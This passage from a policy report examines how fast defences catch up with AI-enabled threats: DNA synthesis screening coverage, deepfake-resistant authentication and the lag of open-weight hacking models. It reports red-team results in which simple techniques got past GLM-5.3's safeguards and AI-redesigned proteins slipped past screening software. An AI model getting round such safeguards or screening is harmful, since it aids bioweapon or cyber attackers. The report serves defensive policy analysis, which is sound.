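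Experts also disagree about how urgent the problem is. Epstein and colleagues describe one group that regards screening as largely for show, because universities already supervise dangerous research. A second group supports it mainly to protect the industry's reputation and limit its liability, and a third fears that AI will let many more people engineer a pandemic. Because specialists were so divided, a government could postpone the issue with little political risk. That may be changing. In an open letter that GEN published in June 2026, scientists and technology executives jointly supported a mandate.

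### How much does partial coverage protect?

IFP's 80 percent target for 2030 counts suppliers that screen both orders and customers. The nonprofit Sentinel Bio built the model behind the target in 2025 with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. The model is a Markov chain, in which a would-be attacker moves between steps, such as giving up or trying another supplier, with given probabilities. In the model, police may also arrest the attacker, either before any order or after a supplier reports an order.

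A simplified version explains why low coverage achieves so little. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen and e the probability that their screening catches a dangerous order. If the attacker chooses a supplier at random, an attempt fails with probability b = ce. After each failure, let s be the probability that the attacker is arrested or gives up. The attacker eventually succeeds with probability

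P = (1 − b) / (1 − b(1 − s))

The numerator is the chance of success on a single attempt, and the denominator allows for repeated attempts. The table shows P when e is 90 percent and s is 30 percent, both for an attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen and for one who identifies an unscreened supplier on half of all attempts.

| Suppliers that screen | Success if the attacker can't tell who screens | Success if the attacker can tell half the time |
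|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 99% |
| 20% | 94% | 97% |
| 50% | 80% | 92% |
| 60% | 74% | 90% |
| 80% | 56% | 86% |
| 90% | 44% | 83% |

In the middle column, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent reduces the attacker's chances by 3 percentage points, while raising it from 80 to 90 percent reduces them by 13. An attacker turned away by one supplier will probably succeed at the next if few suppliers screen, but if most do, each failure leads to another risky attempt. Sentinel Bio's model has a similar curve, but protection rises more sharply once coverage passes 50 to 60 percent. Deterrence, which the simplified version leaves out, may account for some of the difference.

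Deterrence works by stopping attackers before they place an order. If 80 percent of suppliers screen and half of all would-be attackers decide the risk of arrest is too high, the chance that a would-be attacker gets the material falls from 56 to 28 percent. IFP's comparison with LoJack, the hidden car transmitter, is weaker than it looks. Car thieves usually steal many cars, so even a small risk per theft adds up until the police catch them, whereas someone planning a biological attack may need to succeed only once.

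Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, takes the opposite view from IFP, arguing that the system is only as strong as its weakest link because orders cross borders easily and a country without rules can become a safe haven. Effective control, on this view, would require a binding international agreement. In the simplified model, Berman is right about an attacker who can always identify an unscreened supplier, because b is then zero and the attacker succeeds at any coverage below 100 percent. The right-hand column shows that even partial knowledge removes most of the protection. An attacker with partial knowledge still succeeds 86 percent of the time at 80 percent coverage.

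The disagreement is therefore largely about what attackers know and how much risk they will accept. An intelligence service could probably find out which companies screen, and it may have other sources of dangerous material. A person working alone has fewer ways to find out and more reason to fear the police. High but incomplete coverage should stop some lone attackers, whose abilities AI would increase most. Berman doubts that countries will agree on a treaty soon and proposes that large economies use access to their markets as leverage instead, which is close to what IFP wants in practice.

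IFP warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen, because the lists also reveal which ones don't. The November policy may make this problem worse. Scientists with federal grants need to know which suppliers are certified, and for the 2024 framework Johns Hopkins University kept a public list of companies that said they complied. A law covering every supplier in a country would reveal much less, because a buyer would have to assume that all of them screen. This is a reason to prefer the bills in Congress, in addition to the extra buyers they would cover.

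The probabilities behind the 80 percent figure have to come from judgment, because nobody has data on how often people try to buy dangerous DNA or how they react to a refusal. IFP's guide doesn't give the probabilities it used, and Sentinel Bio provides the model on request but hasn't published it. The curve also covers only gene-length DNA bought by mail. Sentinel Bio, where the guide's authors work, funds screening projects and has an interest in showing that the target is within reach. The general conclusion that the last part of the rollout protects more than the first is more reliable, because it holds in the simplified version of the model for any values of e and s between 0 and 1.

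Coverage is unknown. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, report that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. The total is much larger than IFP's 200, probably because it includes makers of shorter DNA. The researchers recommend helping suppliers in poorer countries to adopt screening in stages. If IFP's curve is right, the early stages will add little protection by themselves, but they are necessary to reach the level of coverage where protection rises steeply.

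### Benchtop synthesizers

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. The new US policy also covers their use by allowing federally funded laboratories to buy only machines that can't run a job until verified screening software has approved it. The machines may work offline only under conditions that NIST has checked.

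The policy covers new benchtop synthesizers but exempts those already in laboratories. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins told *Science* that this exemption leaves many devices open to misuse. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines or offer trade-ins but doesn't require them to. As with industrial controllers, coverage therefore grows only as owners replace their old machines.

Few laboratories have a DNA synthesis machine yet, but IFP's guide forecasts that the machines will spread and make longer sequences. Building controls into new models is far easier than retrofitting thousands of old ones, so an early rule would do much more than a late one. If the number of machines doubled every two years and none had controls until a rule took effect, a two-year delay would double the number of uncontrolled machines, which could stay in use for a decade or more.

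Hardly anyone is working on the security of DNA synthesis. IFP counted fewer than 50 people worldwide who work on it full-time, and none who devoted all their time to benchtop machines. Five months later, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that, as far as they could tell, this was still true. Their employer, Sentinel Bio, was trying to hire someone to take on this work.

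### AI-designed sequences and the screening software

AI can also make screening software less effective. In October 2025, a team that included Microsoft, two large DNA suppliers and several developers of screening tools published a test in *Science*. They used AI to redesign harmful proteins and found that some tools no longer recognized the DNA that encodes them. After developers patched the software, it flagged 97 percent of the malicious orders in a second test.

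The danger in 2025 was smaller than the first result suggests. In laboratory tests, a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way didn't reliably keep their function, so a sequence that got past the software might not have worked. IFP concluded in June 2026 that getting more suppliers to screen was more urgent than defending against AI-designed sequences. Monrad and colleagues sounded more concerned in November, writing that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate without more patches, and that new laboratory techniques mean screening gene-length DNA is no longer enough by itself. They are funding software that tries to predict what a sequence does instead of only comparing it with known pathogens.

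Developers can send an update to every supplier that uses their screening software, without waiting for a legislature. Legal delays still matter most, because an update doesn't help at suppliers that never installed the software.

### When might the threat arrive?

Materials are no longer much of an obstacle. IFP says the genetic material for the 2002 poliovirus experiment cost $300,000 then and would cost less than $1,000 now. The remaining barrier is largely skill, including practical knowledge that scientists learn at the bench and find hard to write down. When an AI-enabled threat arrives depends on how much of that skill an AI model can replace.

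The best direct evidence is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 people without biology experience did eight weeks of laboratory work, some with access to AI models. Access made no significant difference to how many completed a core set of tasks of the kind needed to make a virus. According to IFP, though, the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. This suggests that AI helped somewhat, although the 17 results aren't independent because the same people attempted many of the tasks. Few novices are likely to finish such a demanding sequence in eight weeks with or without AI, and a trial of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

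The trial, which Sentinel Bio helped fund, tested models from mid-2025. No comparable trial has tested the models of late 2026. IFP thinks this trial will more likely than not be the last of its kind to find no effect.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of the company's two biology thresholds, which covers help with known types of chemical or biological weapons. In November, the company judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. A company may treat a threshold as reached because it can't rule out the danger, so the September decision doesn't prove that a novice could make a weapon with the model's help.

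Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by about eight months. At that rate, a downloadable equivalent of Opus 5.5 would appear around May 2027, five months before the US policy takes full effect. The lag in biology may be longer or shorter, and an attacker would still need a laboratory. But even in October 2027, the policy will not cover private buyers or existing machines, and neither chamber has passed the bill that would cover those buyers.

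## How long does it take to replace authentication that deepfakes can fool?

A single company can replace its own logins within a few years. Doing the same for a whole population takes longer, and the European Union's attempt is about to miss its deadline. Attackers already have the tools they need. In February 2023, a journalist used an AI-generated voice to get into their own bank account, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. If the threat dates from then, voice passwords have been exposed for almost four years.

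### Four checks and their replacements

Authentication means checking that people are who they say they are. Deepfakes threaten four common ways of doing this, and no single replacement works for all of them.

| Check | What the attacker imitates | What removes the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A voice on the phone | A colleague, relative or customer | Confirmation through a second channel |
| A face on a video call | A colleague's face and voice, live | Confirmation through a second channel |
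| A selfie or document sent to open an account | A face and an identity card | A cryptographically signed identity credential |
| A voiceprint used as a password | The features of a voice that software measures | Phishing-resistant login |

A cloned voice on the phone has to convince a person. In February 2026 Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, chief executive of the parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. It asked for urgent transfers to save a deal abroad, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026). The criminals also used AI to copy the voice of a well-known business lawyer. Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Molesini believed the request and had the finance department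 arrange the payments. About €95 million went abroad, and €36 million of it was still missing in September, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026).

Video calls are no safer. ABA Banking Journal (2026) describes a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a call from a fake chief financial officer. The details match a fraud against the engineering firm Arup in early 2024, in which an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of several colleagues. In both cases, a second channel could have exposed the fraud. A second channel is any route to the supposed sender that the attacker doesn't control, such as a phone number already in the company directory.

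Opening an account online is harder to protect because the bank has had no earlier contact with the applicant. It may ask for a photo of an identity card and a selfie, or for a short video to show that the applicant is a living person. An attacker can forge the pictures or feed the app a generated video in place of the camera's. With a signed credential, the bank doesn't have to judge pictures. A government checks the person once and puts a file on their phone with a signature that only the government's secret key could have produced. Anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The phone also has to prove that it holds a key of its own, so a stolen copy of the file doesn't work on another phone.

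Signed media extends the idea to recordings. A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of where the file came from and how it was edited. A company could use this to show that a video of its chief executive is genuine. But a missing signature is weak evidence of a fake, since most genuine recordings have none and anyone can remove one. Signed media therefore helps little when an employee has to decide during a phone call whether the caller is really the boss.

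A voiceprint is a stored model of a customer's voice, which the bank's software compares with the caller's speech. According to Biometric Update's *Barclays employs voice biometrics to authenticate phone banking customers*, Barclays began testing the technology in 2013 and offered it to all personal customers in 2016. It could recognize them from their first few words. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints and called it "crazy" that some banks still accepted them, as quoted in Senapati's *From Voice to Device Biometrics*.

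### How phishing-resistant login works

A password is a secret shared by the user and the website, and so is a six-digit code sent by text message. A phisher uses a fake website or a convincing phone call to trick the user into giving up that secret. Phishing-resistant login has no such secret for the user to give away. Its most common form is the passkey.

1. When a user registers with a bank, the user's phone, computer or USB security key creates two matching keys for that bank's website alone. It keeps the private key and sends the bank the public one.
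2. At each login, the bank sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the web address that is asking for it. The device looks for a key that belongs to that address.
4. The user unlocks the key with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. The device does this comparison itself and sends none of them to the bank.
5. The device signs the challenge and the address with the private key, and the bank checks the signature with the public key.

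A copied voice is useless here because no step accepts a voice. A copied face could at most unlock the device, and the attacker would need to be holding it. If the user follows a link to a fake site with a similar address, the device has no key for that address, so it has nothing to send. Recording a genuine login doesn't help either, because the next login will use a different challenge. A thief who steals the bank's whole database gets only public keys, which can check signatures but can't make them.

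Most consumers use passkeys that sync between their phones and computers through an account with a company such as Apple or Google. Businesses mostly choose passkeys that can't leave one piece of hardware, according to Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication*. Syncing is convenient when a phone breaks, but it makes the passkeys only as safe as the account that stores them.

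### What a stronger login leaves open

When customers lose their phones, a bank has to let them back into their accounts. If it does so after a phone call or a selfie, an attacker can claim to have lost a phone, so an account is no safer than its recovery procedure. Customers can regain access without a weak procedure if they register a second key in advance or visit a branch with a passport, but many will do neither.

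Enrollment has a similar weakness. Cryptography can prove that the same device is logging in again, but someone first has to establish whose device it is. If a criminal passes that first check with a generated face, the cryptography will protect the criminal's access to an account in another person's name. Signed credentials move this problem to the government office that issues them. That office can at least require people to appear in person, and it would need to do so far less often than if every bank checked its own customers.

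Help desks can undo almost any protection, since their job is to help people who are locked out. In July 2020 attackers talked their way into Twitter's internal tools and hijacked more than 130 prominent accounts for a Bitcoin scam. Provos (2026), in *The Day After the Zero-Days*, says the damage was so wide because the tools could reach any user's account, and recommends giving support staff access only to the account named in a current support ticket. An attacker who deceives a staff member then gets access to only that account.

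Employees can also approve a fraudulent payment themselves. The Fideuram transfers came from the bank's own finance department, so a stronger login would not have stopped them. A login confirms only that the right employee is making the payment, and that employee may be acting on a false request.

### Fifteen years of rollout

Google began using hardware keys internally around 2010, after a break-in known as Operation Aurora. According to Provos, it has reported no successful phishing of an employee's login since. The record is more certain from early 2017, when Google began to require the keys of all employees. In 2018 it told the security journalist Brian Krebs that nobody had phished its staff since that change. By these dates, Google took about seven years to go from first use to requiring the keys of everyone, even though it could write its own software and tell its staff which devices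 to use.

Provos writes that most large organizations still rely on shared secrets. Many of their older programs assume that a password is enough, and changing the login method breaks the connections between those programs. The engineers who could fix this were scarce and tended to work for a handful of large technology companies. A company that buys a new payroll system can demand passkey support, but the warehouse program it installed in 2005 may accept only a password until somebody replaces it.

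Consumers have had a simpler option since 2022, when Apple, Google and Microsoft announced joint support for passkeys. The best measure of adoption comes from services that have offered passkeys for one to three years, including Amazon, PayPal and TikTok. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes the standard, reported in *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025) that 93 percent of these services' accounts could use a passkey, 36 percent had one and 26 percent of logins used one. More than half of the accounts were therefore ready for passkeys but had none, which suggests that the technology was no longer the main obstacle for these companies.

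In May 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated that 5 billion passkeys were in use. It also surveyed 11,000 consumers in ten countries and reported that 75 percent had enabled at least one. Descope's *2026 FIDO Report* puts the figure for the year before at 69 percent and adds that only 40 percent of people use passkeys on most of their accounts. The alliance's survey was online, so it was unlikely to reach people who avoid new technology. Even if the survey is right, at 6 percentage points a year the remaining quarter would need about four more years to enable a first passkey. They will probably take longer, because the easiest people to persuade have already signed up.

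In the same research, 68 percent of organizations had deployed passkeys for their staff or were doing so, but only 28 percent had stopped using passwords entirely. The alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) covers only organizations with at least 500 employees, so it leaves out small firms, which are likely to be furthest behind.

The difference between 68 and 28 percent matters a great deal in the exposure model. A passkey saves the user time and reduces occasions for phishing, but an account that also accepts a password is still open to someone who steals the password. If coverage means accounts that a criminal can't phish, adding passkeys may hardly raise it for years, until the company removes the password login. DNA screening has a similar threshold, but there the attacker has to search for an unprotected supplier, while a login page offers the weaker method to everyone.

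### Government guidelines and the European wallet

NIST took more than two and a half years to move the latest US federal digital identity guidelines, Special Publication 800-63-4, from first draft in December 2022 to final version in the summer of 2025. The previous version dated from 2017. Agencies that require two-factor login must now offer at least one phishing-resistant option. People can still choose a weaker method at the middle security level, but the highest level permits only phishing-resistant methods. The guidelines also cover forged media and fake video fed into an identity check. Agencies still have to change their systems after the guidelines are published.

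The European Union has a more ambitious plan. Every member state must offer its residents a digital identity wallet, a phone app that holds signed versions of documents such as identity cards and driving licenses. A bank could get proof of a customer's name and age from the wallet without needing a selfie. The European Commission proposed the law in June 2021, and it entered into force on May 20, 2024, according to the Commission's *New round of EU Digital Identity Wallet implementing regulations adopted*. Countries must deliver the wallets by December 24, 2026, which is 24 months after more detailed rules took effect, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* from RIA, Estonia's information systems authority.

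Almost no EU country will meet the deadline for launching a digital identity wallet. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026) quotes a draft in which the EU's cybersecurity agency wrote that nobody had deployed or certified a wallet in early 2026, and that it expected no security standard by the end of the year. By mid-September three countries had delivered wallets, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). On December 2 a senior Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, said that practically no country would meet the deadline and that the Commission was still working on the certification requirements. Latvia was still preparing regulations and procurement. The wallet is now likely to launch in the first half of 2027, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

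The counts differ partly because countries define a finished wallet differently. An anonymous tracking site, *eIDAS 2.0 · European Digital Identity*, listed four countries as live in June, one more than Euronews found three months later. Richard Esplin of the identity company Dock Labs had predicted in Biometric Update's *Will the EUDI Wallet be ready in 2026* that "availability" would not mean the same thing everywhere. The same article reported that Malta expected to have only a partly working wallet and that Bulgaria hadn't begun building a state wallet.

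Launching the wallet in 2027 will not end the period in which deepfakes can fool identity checks. The tracking site lists about December 2027 as the expected date from which banks and large online platforms must accept the wallet, but it is a weak source and marks the date as unconfirmed. Use will also be voluntary. As long as a bank accepts selfies from customers without a wallet, a criminal can pretend to be one of them. The wallet will fully protect account opening only when banks can refuse selfies or ask those customers to visit a branch, which would be unpopular with people who have no smartphone.

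### Are banks giving up voice login?

Banks seem to be adding checks around voice login more than abandoning it. American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes banks that acknowledge the danger of cloned voices and faces and are working on extra verification. Some banks were still introducing voice login after it had failed publicly. In May 2024, fifteen months after the journalist's test, the Bank of Ireland announced a new telephone system with voice authentication, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*. The bank receives more than 11,000 calls a day and wanted to answer them faster.

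A bank can reasonably keep voice as one signal among several. If it also checks that the call comes from the customer's registered phone, a copied voice won't be enough, and the voice check still stops some less skilled criminals. The danger is letting a good voice match replace the other checks. Nobody has published a count of how many banks still allow this, so how quickly they are ending the practice is unknown.

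### Can people or software recognize a deepfake?

People can't reliably detect deepfakes, which adds to the need to replace authentication that depends on their judgment. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that people's average accuracy across audio, images, text and video was about 56 percent, with a margin of error that included 50 percent, the score for guessing. In Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), participants who compared a cloned voice with the real person's voice judged them to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. When participants had to say whether a voice was real or generated, they recognized the generated ones only about 60 percent of the time.

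These experiments probably overstate how well people detect fakes. The participants knew that some of the material was fake and had no other task, while an employee on the phone expects a genuine call and may be in a hurry. Voice generators have also improved since then.

Deepfake detection software does well on the test sets that researchers build but much worse on material that circulates in practice. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, more than 56 hours of audio and almost 2,000 images from social media and from users of a detection service. Publicly available detectors scored 45 to 50 percent lower on a standard metric with this material than with older tests. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts, who have far more time than a call center does.

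Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. ABA Banking Journal cites industry data from 2024 in which about one in 750 calls to banks was flagged as potentially fraudulent. If that is the true rate of fraud, consider a detector that catches 90 percent of fraudulent calls and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine ones. Out of 75,000 calls, it would flag 90 fraudulent ones and about 750 from honest customers, so roughly eight in nine alarms would be false. A bank could use such a detector to decide which callers need another check, but not to decide who gets into an account.

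### What the open window has cost

The best count comes from the FBI, which collects reports of internet crime from the American public. In 2025 it received about a million complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. It also marked, for the first time, which complaints mentioned AI. There were 22,364, with losses of $893 million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

| Crime type | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
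|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All types | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

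The $893 million includes fraud that doesn't involve deepfakes. Most of it comes from investment scams, in which criminals use AI to hold thousands of written conversations and to make videos of celebrities. Some victims may have mentioned AI only because the fake investment claimed to use it. The frauds most relevant to the checks discussed here are business email compromise (a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment), fake support and government impersonation. Together they cost about $6 billion, and complaints that mention AI account for $57 million of that, or just under 1 percent. Calls that imitate a relative in distress, perhaps the best-known use of voice cloning, cost slightly more than $5 million.

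The true figures are probably higher. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* explains that a complaint counts only if the victim mentioned AI, and a victim of a good voice clone may never suspect one. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. The Fideuram fraud happened in February, but newspapers reported it only in September. It alone moved more than three times as much money as all the AI-linked business email compromise in the FBI's 2025 count, so the yearly total depends heavily on whether a few very large frauds are reported.

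Other figures are less useful. According to ABA Banking Journal, synthetic-voice attacks on financial institutions increased about twentyfold in 2024, but this measures attacks rather than losses and starts from a low number. American Banker cites a Deloitte projection that losses will rise from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The 2023 figure is almost the same as the $12.5 billion that Americans reported losing to all internet crime that year in complaints to the FBI, so it presumably includes much fraud that didn't involve deepfakes.

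Ordinary impersonation is still the larger problem, and better logins would help with part of that too. In 2025 the FBI received about 4,700 complaints about criminals taking over accounts, often by posing as the bank's support staff. The losses came to $360 million, twelve times those from AI-linked business email compromise. A customer with a passkey has no password or code to read out to such a caller, although the caller could still talk them into making a transfer. Replacing passwords would therefore help however common deepfakes become.

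### Did the losses speed up the replacement?

There is little sign that these large programs were a response to deepfakes. Google reacted to an attack, but it was an ordinary intrusion long before voice cloning, and the reaction took years to complete. The large technology companies announced their support for passkeys nine months before the journalist's bank test, mainly to deal with stolen passwords. NIST had also published its first draft by then. The Bank of Ireland went ahead with voice login afterward. The European wallet has fallen behind a schedule that the EU set when cloned voices were already cheap. In the model's terms, the response share for these programs looks close to zero.

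This evidence can't rule out a faster response inside individual companies. A bank that loses millions may change its payment rules the next day without announcing it. The FBI has no figures on AI-related losses for 2024 or earlier, so nobody can compare their growth with the growth in passkey use. Passkey adoption might have been even slower without the publicity about deepfakes.

One reason for a weak response is that the people who lose money aren't the ones who would have to fix the authentication. A person who loses savings to a cloned voice can't make a bank replace its telephone system. The bank sees mostly ordinary fraud in its accounts and has to weigh the benefit of a stronger check against the annoyance to customers. A single company that bears the loss itself, such as Fideuram, also has the power to change things, so it is more likely to react quickly.

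### The case for simply calling back

Much of this doesn't need new technology. A company can decide this week that nobody sends a large payment before calling the person who asked for it, on a number from the company's own records. Molesini could have called Messina to check. A family can agree on a password in one conversation. Either measure would defeat even a perfect copy of a voice, because the attacker usually can't answer the real person's phone or give the password.

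The objection is largely right for large payments, so the most expensive deepfake frauds are not calendar-bound in principle. A callback is a compensating control, like the firewall in front of an old pump controller, and takes a few minutes per payment. Criminals can sometimes get around it by taking over a victim's phone number (SIM swapping), but the FBI received only 971 complaints about SIM swapping in 2025, with losses of $17 million.

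A company can write such a rule in a week, but people may still break it. Security advisers have recommended callbacks against fake payment requests for many years, yet business email compromise cost Americans $3 billion in 2025. Losses among victims over 60 rose 48 percent in a year, to $568 million. The fraudulent request is usually urgent and often confidential, and it seems to come from someone the employee doesn't want to question. At Fideuram, the chairman himself believed the request, and the finance department was used to following his instructions.

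Companies can make the rule harder to break by building it into the payment system. The software can block transfers above a certain amount until a second employee, who was not part of the conversation, confirms the request with its supposed sender. Provos generally favors such controls because they work without anyone having to recognize an attack. Adding one to an existing payment system may take months instead of weeks, particularly if the bank or a software supplier has to make the change, but that is still much faster than replacing every login.

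Callbacks also can't secure every check that deepfakes threaten. The Bank of Ireland can't call back 11,000 people a day at reasonable cost, though it can ask those who have its app to confirm requests there. A bank also has no trusted number for someone opening a first account. These checks still need the slow replacements, and the old methods will stay open to attackers until the last people switch.

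## How much warning do defenders get, and do they act on it?

In hacking ability, the best AI models anyone can download have recently trailed the best ones that companies keep on their own servers by about four to seven months, which gives defenders that much warning. An organization that can harden its systems within half a year can make good use of it. Slower defenses can't be ready in time, and past cases suggest that a warning alone seldom makes anyone start on them sooner.

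### How far downloadable models trail

The research group Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by checking when a closed model first reached the score that an open-weight model has just achieved. Its *Open-weight models* puts the average lag in general ability at about three months in October 2025. Since January 2026 the lag has averaged four months, a difference in ability that Epoch AI compares to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

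The lag in hacking ability seems to be longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as working out how a program works without its source code, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI treats the simulated attack as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

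Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the latest estimate, for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the two results don't show whether the lag has grown since the summer.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The spread of one capability gives a more concrete measure of how much warning defenders get. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, could build complete, working attacks by itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared the same month and did about as well in AISI's tests, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*. But GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so OpenAI could still watch for misuse and ban users.

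Downloadable models took longer. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. The agencies still considered it able to attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in.

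Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding flaws than planned. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company released them on August 28. That was 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

Whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview depends on the test. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) describes one in which the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own comparison with the newer Mythos 5. The two were about equal at finding flaws, but on a test of exploiting them GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78 percent. Attackers had therefore roughly caught up with April's closed models but not with August's.

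Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and had predicted this spread, so it isn't a neutral judge. However, CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

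Some attackers have to wait longer for a model they can run. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. A criminal gang can rent a suitable machine, but a lone amateur may have to wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year of their release.

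### Months of warning and years of work

The table compares the 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 with the time several defenses need. The last column assumes that defenders start on the first day and work at an even pace.

| Defense | Time needed | Share finished in 143 days |
|---|---|---|
| Fully patching a known exploited flaw (median) | 43 days | All |
| Phasing in the US policy on DNA screening | 340 days | 42% |
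| Patching health care technology at scale | More than a year | Less than 40% |
| Replacing one outdated EPA system | 41 months | 11% |
| Cyber Resilience Act, from proposal to full application | 63 months | 7% |
| Hardware login keys for all Google employees | About 7 years | 6% |

Assuming an even pace is generous for a replacement project, which may protect nothing until the new system is running. But defenders can start before a frontier model appears. Toner counts the buffer from when people can clearly forecast a capability, and thought in 2025 that it had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. By that count, biosecurity officials had well over a year before the White House published its screening policy in November 2026.

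For a single software flaw, defenders may get no warning. Mozilla's developers publish the code for a fix before the finished update reaches Firefox users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Who gets a model first

A developer can give defenders a lead by restricting a model's release. Ee and Kraprayoon introduced the term "differential access" for this in a 2025 report, meaning shaping access to AI's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Restrictions should depend on the danger. The developer can promote a low-risk tool widely, for example by publishing or subsidizing it, and can manage access to a riskier one by verifying and monitoring users. It should deny access to the most dangerous models by default, admitting only a few defenders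 or testing other organizations' systems for them.

The 2025 report also proposed a small coalition of "keystone defenders", organizations whose software many others depend on. Project Glasswing followed this idea closely, and its partners included Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. When Apple fixes a flaw before attackers can find it, everyone who installs the update benefits. OpenAI chose broader access, with several levels of permission for defenders to use its GPT-5.4-Cyber model.

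Ee and Kraprayoon compare a lead to China's "zero Covid" policy, which kept the virus out for about two years but led to a wave of deaths when it ended, partly because many old people were unvaccinated. They don't claim that a lead is enough, and they want governments to do three further things with the time to avoid a similar outcome in cybersecurity.

- Decide whom to help first. A company that runs security for thousands of small businesses can reach many of them at once, while a water utility matters because its failure would do so much damage.
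- Turn models into tools that a utility or hospital can use. National laboratories could build digital copies of control systems so that nobody has to test on a working plant.
- Send engineers to install the tools, since many of these organizations can't do it themselves.

They expect the market to be slow at this because the customers are small and all need something different. Events in 2026 support this. Suppliers of industrial systems were still waiting for access to Mythos in May. Anthropic didn't have a program for defenders of operational technology until October, when GLM-5.3 was already available to download. Large software companies got most of the lead time, although they could also have acted fastest without it.

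### Nonproliferation or resilience

Restricted release delays attackers by months. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists for much longer, much as governments have long done with nuclear material, because they think defense can't catch up in the areas that matter most. An engineered virus would spread while scientists were still working on a treatment, and many existing viruses still have no cure. Operators of power grids and waterworks leave flaws open for years, and an attacker has to find only one. The three accept that frequently updated software such as Chrome is easier to defend.

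Toner objects that any fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper, so the controls would have to reach more and more people. Bernardi and colleagues likewise expect control to become less feasible as the number of developers grows. But Toner also finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two so that defenders can adapt, which is close to Toner's own position.

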